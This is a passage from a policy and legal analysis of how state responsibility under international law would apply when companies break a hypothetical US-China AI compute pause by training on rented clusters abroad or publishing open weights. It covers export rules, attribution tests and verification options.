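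Most of these details come from unnamed people who spoke to two newspapers, and the reports give the size of the clusters but not of any training run. There is little doubt that the general practice exists, though. Nvidia defended it openly, and Tan notes that many of the contracts in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years. These contracts may now be harder to renew or expand, because a US rule in force from 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

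### What American companies run in the Gulf

American developers have less reason to go abroad, because they can buy the best chips at home. Their largest foreign project is Stargate UAE, a cluster in Abu Dhabi that the state-backed Emirati firm G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It is part of a larger campus based on an agreement between the U.S. and Emirati governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

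Stargate UAE does not appear to be training anything yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed it as under construction on 23 November 2026, and Epoch's satellite analysis found two partly finished buildings and no computing power in operation. In October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start in 2026 but gave no specific date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

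The design may also change. In March 2026 Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later it named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners now want a network of smaller sites, some underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Such sites would be harder to watch by satellite, so a rival worried about training there would depend more on Emirati cooperation.

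A cluster of AMD chips in Saudi Arabia was serving customers by September 2026. It belongs to a joint venture with Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the cluster as suitable for training and running models, but does not identify the customers. In October, Humain announced another 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an American customer. The National could not name that customer in *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

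The clearest American plan to train in the Gulf comes from Luma AI, a Californian developer of video models. Martin (2025) reports that Humain led a $900 million investment in Luma on the condition that Luma move much of its computing to Saudi Arabia. Luma's announcement on Business Wire gave training as one purpose of the move, and Entarabi's *Luma AI Moves Part of Its Global Computing Infrastructure to Saudi Arabia* reports that the move had begun by 2026. None of these accounts identifies an American lab that has trained a frontier model in the Gulf. A pause that closed data centres in Texas but not in Abu Dhabi would give American labs a reason to start training there.

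### Is a rented cluster big enough to break the limit?

A B200 can perform roughly 2.25 × 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in the number format commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption, which gives about 9 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second per chip and 1.35 × 10^19 for 15,000 chips. A cluster of that size would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 21 hours and about 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

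The table repeats the calculation for the other clusters. It treats all Blackwell chips as B200s and assumes that the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s. For the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, it uses an estimate of 100,000 chips reported by The Times of Israel.

| Cluster | Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 servers in Malaysia | 2,400 | 12 days | 4 months | 3.3 years |
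| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,300 | 5.6 days | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| Datasection, Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 | 21 hours | 9 days | 86 days |
| ByteDance's plan, Malaysia | 36,000 | 9 hours | 3.6 days | 5 weeks |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 100,000 | 3 hours | 31 hours | 13 days |

These rough figures assume that a developer uses every chip for one run, which a tenant sharing a cluster cannot do, and that the sites in Osaka and Sydney can work together efficiently. Training in a less precise number format, as DeepSeek has done, could cut the times by up to half.

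The choice of compute limit matters much more than these uncertainties. Every cluster in the table could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP within two weeks. To exceed it in 90 days, a tenant would need only about 144 B200-class chips, or two of INF Tech's 32 racks. If the limit were 10^26, the threshold at which Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a run, the tenant would need about 14,000 chips. Governments could then largely ignore INF Tech's cluster and concentrate on a few very large tenants. At 10^27, even ByteDance's planned cluster would take almost a year to reach the limit.

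Tan reports the argument that INF Tech's chips are enough to adapt frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That may be right about models at today's frontier, but a strict pause would also forbid far smaller models, and INF Tech's chips could train one of those in less than a week. They would pass Scher and colleagues' lower limit for further training of existing models, 10^23 FLOP, in about 13 hours.

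A higher limit would therefore spare governments most of the arguments about rented chips, but it would also permit models several times the size of DeepSeek-R1.

### Four candidate rules

Suppose only China and the United States have joined a pause with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and two companies break the limit abroad. The Chinese technology group from the earlier example trains in Malaysia through its Singaporean subsidiary. An American lab trains in Abu Dhabi on chips that an Emirati company owns. Negotiators could choose among four rules for deciding which government answers for each breach.

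| Rule | Chinese run in Malaysia | American run in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| The home state answers | China, if the parent's headquarters decide the matter; Singapore, if the subsidiary's registration does | The United States |
| The host state answers | Malaysia, which has promised nothing | The UAE, which has promised nothing |
| The state of whoever controls the run answers | China, if the team in Shenzhen is in charge | The United States, unless an Emirati partner shares control |
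| Each state answers for its own part | China for its supervision and the United States for its chip licences; Malaysia owes nothing | The United States for both; the UAE owes nothing |

**The home state.** This rule covers both runs even though neither host has joined, which is a large advantage when a pause has only two Parties. But it depends on a good definition of "home". If registration decided it, the developer whose engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur would have changed its home from Singapore to Malaysia by filing papers, while still using the same data centre. The parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all registered in the Cayman Islands, so Britain, which handles the islands' foreign relations, might have to answer for all three.

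Using the ultimate parent's headquarters avoids these results, but companies can move their headquarters too. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its head office to Singapore in 2025. If a company did this a month before a forbidden run, China would no longer be its home and Singapore would not be a Party. An agreement that accepts either registration or headquarters could also count one run twice. A company registered in Delaware and run from Beijing would have two homes, and each government could accuse the other over the same model.

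**The host state.** This rule would work well if every important host joined the pause, because chips and power lines are easier to find than beneficial owners, and the host can switch the machines off. With China and the United States as the only Parties, no government would answer for either run. Both countries could close their frontier clusters at home and continue frontier training abroad without breaching the pause.

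Even among Parties, the rule can make the wrong government responsible. Tan noted in May 2026 that Chinese companies could legally rent computing power inside the United States. If one of them secretly trained a frontier model in Virginia during a pause, the United States would be in breach, and China would have the model as well as legal grounds for a complaint against the United States. Splitting a run between countries creates another gap. A tenant that performed 6 × 10^23 FLOP in Osaka and as much again in Sydney would exceed the limit, but neither Japan nor Australia would have hosted an over-limit run. To close this gap, the agreement would have to apply the limit to each model's total FLOP, wherever the chips are.

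**The controller's state** is identified by who launches the run, who can stop it and who receives the weights. This test is looser than the effective control test in general international law, which requires that the state itself controlled the company. In the Kuala Lumpur case, the developer spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program in China, sent its own engineers and took the weights back to China. The run was therefore Chinese in practice, despite the three Malaysian directors.

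But control is harder to prove than an address. The group in Shenzhen could move its team to Singapore, and investigators would need its internal messages to show who was still making the decisions. Control may also be shared. In Abu Dhabi, the American lab could stop the program, while the Emirati owner could turn off the power. Two states would be responsible for the same training run if both count as controllers, and perhaps neither would be if the rule requires sole control. Drafters could reduce the problem by giving most weight to who receives the finished model, because the pause is meant to stop anyone from obtaining it.

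**Each government could answer for its own part in the training run.** This approach is closest to general international law. It also seems the fairest, since each government would be responsible only for failing to do what it could have done. The danger is that a run may pass through several countries without any of them being at fault. For example, a company could train the model even though China supervised its parent sensibly and American officials licensed the chips in good faith.

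Both governments could also be in breach over the same run. Suppose Chinese regulators ignored the group's invoices and American officials ignored signs that the chips were for a Chinese customer. If the pause covered both failures, each government could claim a right to leave. Under Article 39 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a claimant's own negligence can reduce the reparation it receives, but this does not settle whether the pause survives. Such an agreement would need to provide that one run justifies only one response, however many governments contributed to it.

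### When a host or supplier knowingly helps

A state can also be responsible for helping another to break its promise. Article 16 requires that the state aid another state's wrongful act, that it know the circumstances of that act, and that the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. The International Court of Justice treated the article as customary law in its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre. In its commentary, the International Law Commission cites Libya's 1986 complaint that Britain had let American aircraft use British bases to bomb Tripoli. In the Malaysian run, the data centre would be the equivalent of those bases.

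The first condition excludes many training runs on rented chips. Article 16 covers help to a state, so it does not apply if the Chinese group acted alone and Malaysia helped only a company. The United States could answer that China had committed its own wrong by failing to supervise the group. Article 16 would then apply only if Malaysia had helped with that failure, for example by agreeing with Beijing to hide the customer's identity. If a Chinese ministry had ordered the run, the link between Malaysia's help and a wrong by China would be much simpler.

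Malaysia must also have done something itself. A permit or subsidy from its government counts as Malaysia's act, but a private operator's lease does not. Doing nothing is probably not enough, because the Court said in the Srebrenica case that complicity in genocide requires some positive action, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent by failing to act.

An accuser can do more to change the knowledge condition than any other. Malaysian officials may know that Chinese companies rent chips in their country without knowing about a particular forbidden run. According to the Commission's commentary, a state giving aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it. If Washington sent Malaysia the name of the data centre and evidence of the run, and Malaysia then approved more electricity for the site, it could no longer claim that it didn't know. It might still argue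 that it only wanted the business, since the commentary requires the helper to intend to facilitate the wrongful act. But the article itself mentions only knowledge, and lawyers disagree about how much intent an accuser must prove.

The last condition protects any host that has not joined the pause. Malaysia would be free to train a model of any size itself, so helping China to do so would not make it responsible under Article 16, whatever it knew. The UAE's part in the American run would be easier to prove, given the agreement between the governments and G42's state backing, but it would not be responsible to China either unless it had made a promise of its own.

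A supplier state that is a Party, such as the United States, could not use the last condition as a defence, because the training would be forbidden to it as well. But the complaint about the Malaysian run would be strange, since the United States would have helped China break a promise made to the United States. China would hardly need Article 16 for the Abu Dhabi run, because it could object directly to the American licence for the chips and to American supervision of the lab. The article would be more useful against a third Party, for example if Japan had joined and its government had knowingly financed chips for a run that Beijing had ordered.

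If the host joins the pause, the accuser usually doesn't need to prove complicity, because the host has its own duty to stop over-limit training on its territory, whether the customer is a state or a company. Inspectors can also enter with the host's consent. But a country like Malaysia could be blamed for foreign tenants whose business it barely understands. Nauru had a similar worry about the seabed mining company it sponsored.

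Malaysia could accept a duty to switch off forbidden training runs when a Party gave it evidence of them, without joining the rest of the pause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can impose a duty on an outside state that expressly accepts it in writing. Malaysia would probably want something in return, such as reliable access to American chips.

### Can a home state police a run abroad?

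Home states cannot enter a data centre abroad without the host state's permission, which is a serious objection to making them answer for training runs there. They also might not have time to ask for permission, since a cluster like Datasection's could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than a day.

The Kuala Lumpur case shows how each government can leave the matter to another. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions, though it offered to help other governments monitor sensitive trade, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). China's foreign ministry said that China required its companies to follow local law and opposed coercing other countries into restricting their cooperation with it. China was thus relying on Malaysian rules that did not restrict the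 training. But both governments were responding to American export controls, which neither had promised to enforce, and China would find it harder to give the same answer about a pause it had signed.

A home state can still punish the company at home. The group's headquarters, managers, bank accounts and most of its customers are in China, so Beijing can fine the group, prosecute the managers and forbid anyone to use the model. Companies often bring the weights back to China as well. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, described the practice to Asia Times as exporting the data, training the model and then importing it back.

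A home state can also act before the training run begins. The Kuala Lumpur trips took months to plan, and a lease worth over a billion dollars is difficult to hide from a government that controls large payments abroad, as China's does. According to The Irish Times, China already forbids its technology companies to move private data out of the country, so a company that wants to customise a model with a Chinese client's data has to train it in China. Beijing could also require companies to register foreign leases of AI chips before signing them.

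Governments have punished companies for conduct abroad in other fields. Since 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has let the United States prosecute American companies that bribe foreign officials, without sending police abroad. But a home state may choose not to enforce such a law. In February 2025 Donald Trump ordered a pause in enforcement, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage, and prosecutors resumed in June under narrower guidelines. A home state would be more tempted to be lenient about a forbidden AI model, because it might benefit from the model.

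Punishment at home works best against large companies with a lot to lose there. It would do less to deter a start-up whose founders were ready to emigrate with the weights. It also cannot undo the training run by itself. China could order the group in Shenzhen to delete the model, but it would need Malaysia's help to check that no copy remained on the rented servers.

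## Can governments tell whose training run it is, and stop it?

Governments can usually find a large data centre and often identify its main customer, but they find it much harder to prove who owns that customer and whether a government was behind the run. This limits any duty to prevent, because a state is at fault only for what it could have known about and stopped. In the Malaysian example, China is best placed to question the company, Malaysia controls the site and the United States controls the supply of new chips, so no single government has both the knowledge and the power needed to stop the run.

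### What the United States requires as supplier

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a rule on rented chips. It took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if the seller knows they will go to an overseas data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to a company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

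Under the rule, a customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. The Singaporean subsidiary in the Malaysian example would therefore count as Chinese, although general international law would normally treat it as Singaporean. BIS already used this test for chip sales. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces the test to November 2023 and confirms that it applies to companies outside China.

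*Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) reports that more Chinese technology and chip companies are setting up corporate entities in Singapore and factories in Malaysia to reduce their association with China. Opening a subsidiary in either country would not take a company outside the rule, though moving its headquarters there might.

The American rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 760 H100s. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is about seven times that size. But a tenant just below the threshold could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about 39 days at 40% utilisation. Because the American threshold is based on a cluster's speed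 rather than the total computation in a training run, a pause with that limit would need checks on much smaller tenants.

The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive. Its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS will add up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters to an operator that wants to buy more chips, but it would not stop a training run already under way.

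Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. American export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, so they cannot protect themselves by asking no questions. This is stricter than the Corfu Channel judgment, under which a government that deliberately avoided finding out might sometimes escape responsibility. Because the American rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, a data centre may also need to know what its customer is doing with the chips.

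Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the reporting requirements are met. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

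These rules suit a rivalry better than a reciprocal pause because they would give the US government information about Chinese companies' foreign computing but provide no equivalent check on American labs. In July 2026, BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group of countries, which makes more licence exemptions available there. China would probably want the same scrutiny of American clusters in Abu Dhabi.

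The White House's National Security Council and the Treasury Department directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also been the main American voice on the AI talks with China. If those talks ever turned to a pause, officials could offer to apply the licensing system to both countries' companies.

### Why it took so long to control rented chips

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS could have included conditions on remote access in its export licences for the chips, but Tan found that it had not.

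The Biden administration tried to close part of this gap. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, as Bombach, Brennan and colleagues describe in *Cloud Services Compliance*. A year later BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. Industry and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

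The rescission also removes the control on model weights, so the current rule mainly covers access to chips and does little to stop a finished model from leaving the data centre. In the Kuala Lumpur case, the engineers carried the weights out in their luggage.

Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The House passed the act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, told companies to expect stricter customer verification and more record-keeping.

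The act would still matter after the November rule because it would cover Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres inside the United States. Selling chips to an operator in Virginia is not an export, so the rule does not require a licence even if a Chinese company then rents them. But *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate bill defines cloud services too narrowly. Under a pause, the United States could not easily excuse a gap that its own legislature had already noticed.

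### Can China control its companies abroad?

China has strong powers over companies that have moved abroad, at least if their founders, staff or technology come from China. It used several of these powers against Manus, a start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese law on technology exports and foreign investment. According to press reports in March, officials barred two of the founders from leaving China while the review continued. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

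These powers come from several laws:

- Companies need permission to export technologies on a restricted list. China added some recommendation algorithms to it in 2020, when Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok.
- Regulators review transfers of important or large-scale personal data to other countries.
- Companies must obtain approval for sensitive investments abroad and register many others, including some made through foreign subsidiaries.
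- Border officials can stop citizens from leaving if the authorities believe that their departure would endanger national security.

China has also limited travel by other AI staff. According to 2025 press reports, officials advised leading researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

The Manus case would make it hard for China to argue that it has no power over a company just because it is based in Singapore. But China intervened in that case to keep valuable technology from an American buyer, and it would not have that motive if a company brought a model from a banned training run back to China.

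The existing laws also may not fully cover training on a rented cluster. A lease is not clearly an investment, and a company may be able to train on public data that no export rule covers. China would do better to pass a law that forbids Chinese companies and the subsidiaries they control to train above the limit anywhere.

It would also have to decide who enforces that law. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists Chinese bodies with a stake in AI, including the armed forces and the authorities responsible for the internet, industry, planning, science, foreign affairs, intelligence and policing. It finds that none is clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier models. If Washington reported a suspicious run, the official who received the message might not be able to judge the evidence or order the company to stop.

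### Can the United States control an American lab in the Gulf?

The United States also has considerable power over an American lab abroad, but no federal law currently forbids training above a compute limit. To stop such training, the government would need a new law or perhaps emergency economic powers, which the lab could challenge in court.

American law already applies to people and subsidiaries abroad in related fields. Since October 2022, US citizens and residents have needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if they work for a foreign company. Within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

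A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 is closer to what a pause would need because it sets a compute threshold and covers foreign subsidiaries, although it restricts investment rather than training. It forbids Americans to make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires them to report some investments in companies that develop smaller models. An American company must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop foreign companies it controls from making the prohibited investments.

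The US government has less power than China's to keep researchers at home. It can revoke a passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 in a case about a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad, but an ordinary AI researcher would probably have a stronger case against losing a passport. The government could put more pressure on the lab, through its bank accounts, federal contracts and supply of chips. If Washington learned of a forbidden run in Abu Dhabi and used none of these measures, it could hardly claim it had been powerless to stop the run.

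### What host states ask of data centres

Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE regulate where chips go more strictly than what customers do with them. None is publicly known to require data centres to report every customer's large training runs, so officials could follow all their rules and still learn nothing about a run.

Malaysia tightened its controls in July 2025, after the Kuala Lumpur case became public. Anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, now needs a permit and must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The requirement would help detect chips on their way to China, but it does not apply to a Chinese company that remotely uses chips located in Malaysia.

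In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would receive the machines. Its government has said that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it will not tolerate deception. This approach protects honest trade, but it would not help against a data-centre tenant that openly rented chips for a training run that Singapore's own law allowed.

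The US government sets some of the most important conditions on AI clusters in the UAE. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements. American officials may therefore know more about a cluster in Abu Dhabi than the UAE's published laws would suggest, but China would not automatically receive that information.

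All three countries require most companies to identify the people who ultimately own or control them, usually starting at a stake of about 20% or 25%. Much of this information is closed to the public but available to the authorities. A host country that joined the pause could link these records to data-centre leases, so that companies would have to name their owners before renting a large cluster. That would be cheaper than inspecting every run, but it would only work if the declarations were true.

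### From the building to the government

An accuser has to connect a building to a training run and a customer, then to the customer's beneficial owner and perhaps to a state. Different parties usually hold the evidence for each step.

| What the accuser must show | Useful evidence | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable facility exists | Satellite images, power use, chip sales | Host and supplier states |
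| The chips did an over-limit run | Operating records, staff testimony | Data centre and customer |
| A particular customer ordered it | Lease, account and payment records | Data centre and its bank |
| Somebody else controls the customer | Ownership registers, loans, internal messages | Customer and its home state |
| A government directed the run | Orders, funding terms, officials' messages | The suspected government |

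Finding a large cluster does not show what the customer is using it for. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly for privacy, although they are technically able to. Finding out therefore depends on a provider being willing to look or on a law that requires it to.

The beneficial owner is most often the hardest party to identify, because the company that signed the lease may be in a country that will not share its records. American companies have already objected to ownership checks. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that companies can comply only by tracing each foreign customer to its ultimate owners.

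A company that tries to identify who owns its computing customers may break another country's law. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. China responded to the BIS rule with sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, and the two governments suspended both measures in a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold until 10 January 2027. A pause agreement would need to state that identifying a computing customer's owner is lawful in every Party, or honest operators could be penalised whichever law they obeyed.

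### Two years of investigating Megaspeed

The inquiry into Megaspeed International, a Singaporean company, shows how long such investigations can take. Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls. Renting out computing power, by contrast, was generally legal at the time.

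ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents also carried out checks at the company with Singaporean police that month, and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

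So investigators had a company, a supplier, a former executive and a helpful host government. Yet on 16 November 2026 the two American departments were still referring to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". They may have evidence they cannot publish before a trial, but the public record does not establish where all the chips went, who ultimately benefited or whether any government was involved. A forbidden training run could be over long before investigators answered those questions.

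Some of the delay would have remained even with better evidence, such as ownership records. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid damaging relations with China. Under a pause, a government that valued the agreement might likewise put off an accusation that could end it.

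Megaspeed is an imperfect comparison because investigators were looking for missing chips and had to prepare a possible criminal case. Stopping a training run could require less proof. A host could switch off the machines for a few days while it checked the customer's records, before deciding who owned the customer or whether anyone had committed a crime.

### Checking claims across borders

Under a pause, each side would need some way to check the other's statements before a dispute escalated. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, recommends turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "China is respecting the pause" is too vague to verify, while "This cluster did not perform more than 10^24 FLOP on any one model between March and June" is easier to check, although doing so still requires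 reliable records.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For the Malaysian cluster, oversight might mean inspectors who examine the lease and interview staff. A proof might let the operator demonstrate a fact about its records without handing them over. Infrastructure might include trusted equipment that records how the chips are used. The researchers caution that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others, and that it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries would accept.

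Lawfare describes how a proof could work without exposing a company's secrets. The operator would run an agreed program on its private records, then give the other side the result and evidence that it had used the right program and data. An American inspector might learn, without seeing the model's weights or training methods, that no run had exceeded the limit. The proof would cover only the records that the program examines, so both sides would still need confidence that those records included every large cluster.

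Checking the data centres themselves may be feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Oxford researchers, found that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Some agreements could use existing hardware, while others would need major investment in equipment. At the Malaysian site, inspectors and equipment would also need the host's permission.

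The connection between a company and a government is harder to verify. Equipment in a data centre can help establish that a run took place, but it cannot show that a Chinese official asked for it in a private meeting. Reports from the companies are not enough either. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting does not replace outside verification, and includes whistleblower protection among the possible mechanisms. The best evidence of an informal order may come from an employee who heard it and can safely tell the other Party.

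## Who answers when an open-weight model spreads capability?

When a company publishes a model's weights, no government is automatically responsible for what people later do with them. The publisher's state is responsible only if it had promised to prevent the publication. If somebody abroad then trains the model further, responsibility for that training depends on what their own state had promised. Responsibility therefore depends on which acts the pause covers and when each happened.

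Companies that use published weights may leave no record of a contract or payment, unlike those that rent computing power for a training run, which leaves a lease and a bill however well they are disguised. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them.

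### Three acts in different countries

The Airbnb case involves three acts: Alibaba trained Qwen, Alibaba published its weights, and Airbnb later adapted and used the model. If a pause had been in force, the natural state to question would have been China about the first two acts and the United States about the third.

Publishing a model can involve two countries. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, the Chinese start-up Moonshot uploaded the weights of its Kimi K3 model to Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform, in July 2026. A Chinese company decided to release the model, and an American company distributed copies of it.

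After that, the models quickly become hard to trace. Developers have posted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face alone. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that no central data source shows how far open models have spread, because people can run them on any adequate hardware.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. In a report released in November, their chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and that replacing one could take six months. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports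 that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The chairmen were arguing for a policy, and their case studies cover only three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts it reviewed, that any of the three had broken the law. But the case studies show that a large American company can depend on a Chinese model without making any payment that an investigator could trace.

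### What companies were releasing in late 2026

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Within a day of its launch, it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published that model's weights on 4 November.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is still far above the previous model's score of 33%. Filtering is a real precaution, but anyone with the weights and the removed material can try to train the model on it.

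Companies outside China also publish open-weight models. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If China and the United States agreed to a pause, both Parties would have publishers to supervise, but France would not be bound by the agreement.

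### Before the pause or during it?

Under Article 13 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state can breach only an obligation that binds it when the act occurs. The International Law Commission illustrates this with a nineteenth-century arbitration over similar incidents in which British officials freed slaves from American ships. The umpire held Britain responsible for the earlier incidents, which happened when international law still treated the slave trade as lawful, but not for the later ones, which happened after civilised nations had prohibited it.

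If a pause began in March 2027, Article 13 would protect China from any complaint about Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot had trained and published it months earlier. The table compares this timing with two others and assumes that the pause limits both initial and further training.

| Timing | Original training | Publication | Further training by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published before the pause | No breach | No breach | The user's state may answer |
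| Trained before, published during | No breach | Breach only if the pause restricts publication | The user's state may answer |
| Trained and published during | Possible breach if the run was over the limit | A second breach only if the pause restricts publication | The user's state may answer |

Drafters could most easily overlook the middle row. When a pause begins, several labs will probably have finished but unpublished models. They can no longer train successors, so they may give these models away to win users or hurt a competitor, which a limit on training does not prevent.

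Labs that knew when a ban on publication would start might rush to publish before it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives some protection, because it requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That would give a ministry a reason not to release its own frontier model the week before the ban, but it probably does not oblige a government to stop a private company from doing so. The two governments could instead make the ban take effect on the day they announce the deal.

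### Is a publication that cannot be undone a continuing breach?

Suppose the pause does forbid publication, and a Chinese company publishes a model anyway because regulators were careless. Under Article 14, a breach can be complete when the act is done, even if its effects last, as with a killing, or it can continue for as long as the act does, as with unlawful detention.

The United States could demand that China end the breach only if it counts as a continuing one. Otherwise, it could seek only reparation. The usual first form of reparation is to restore the earlier situation, which is impossible once thousands of people have copies of the model.

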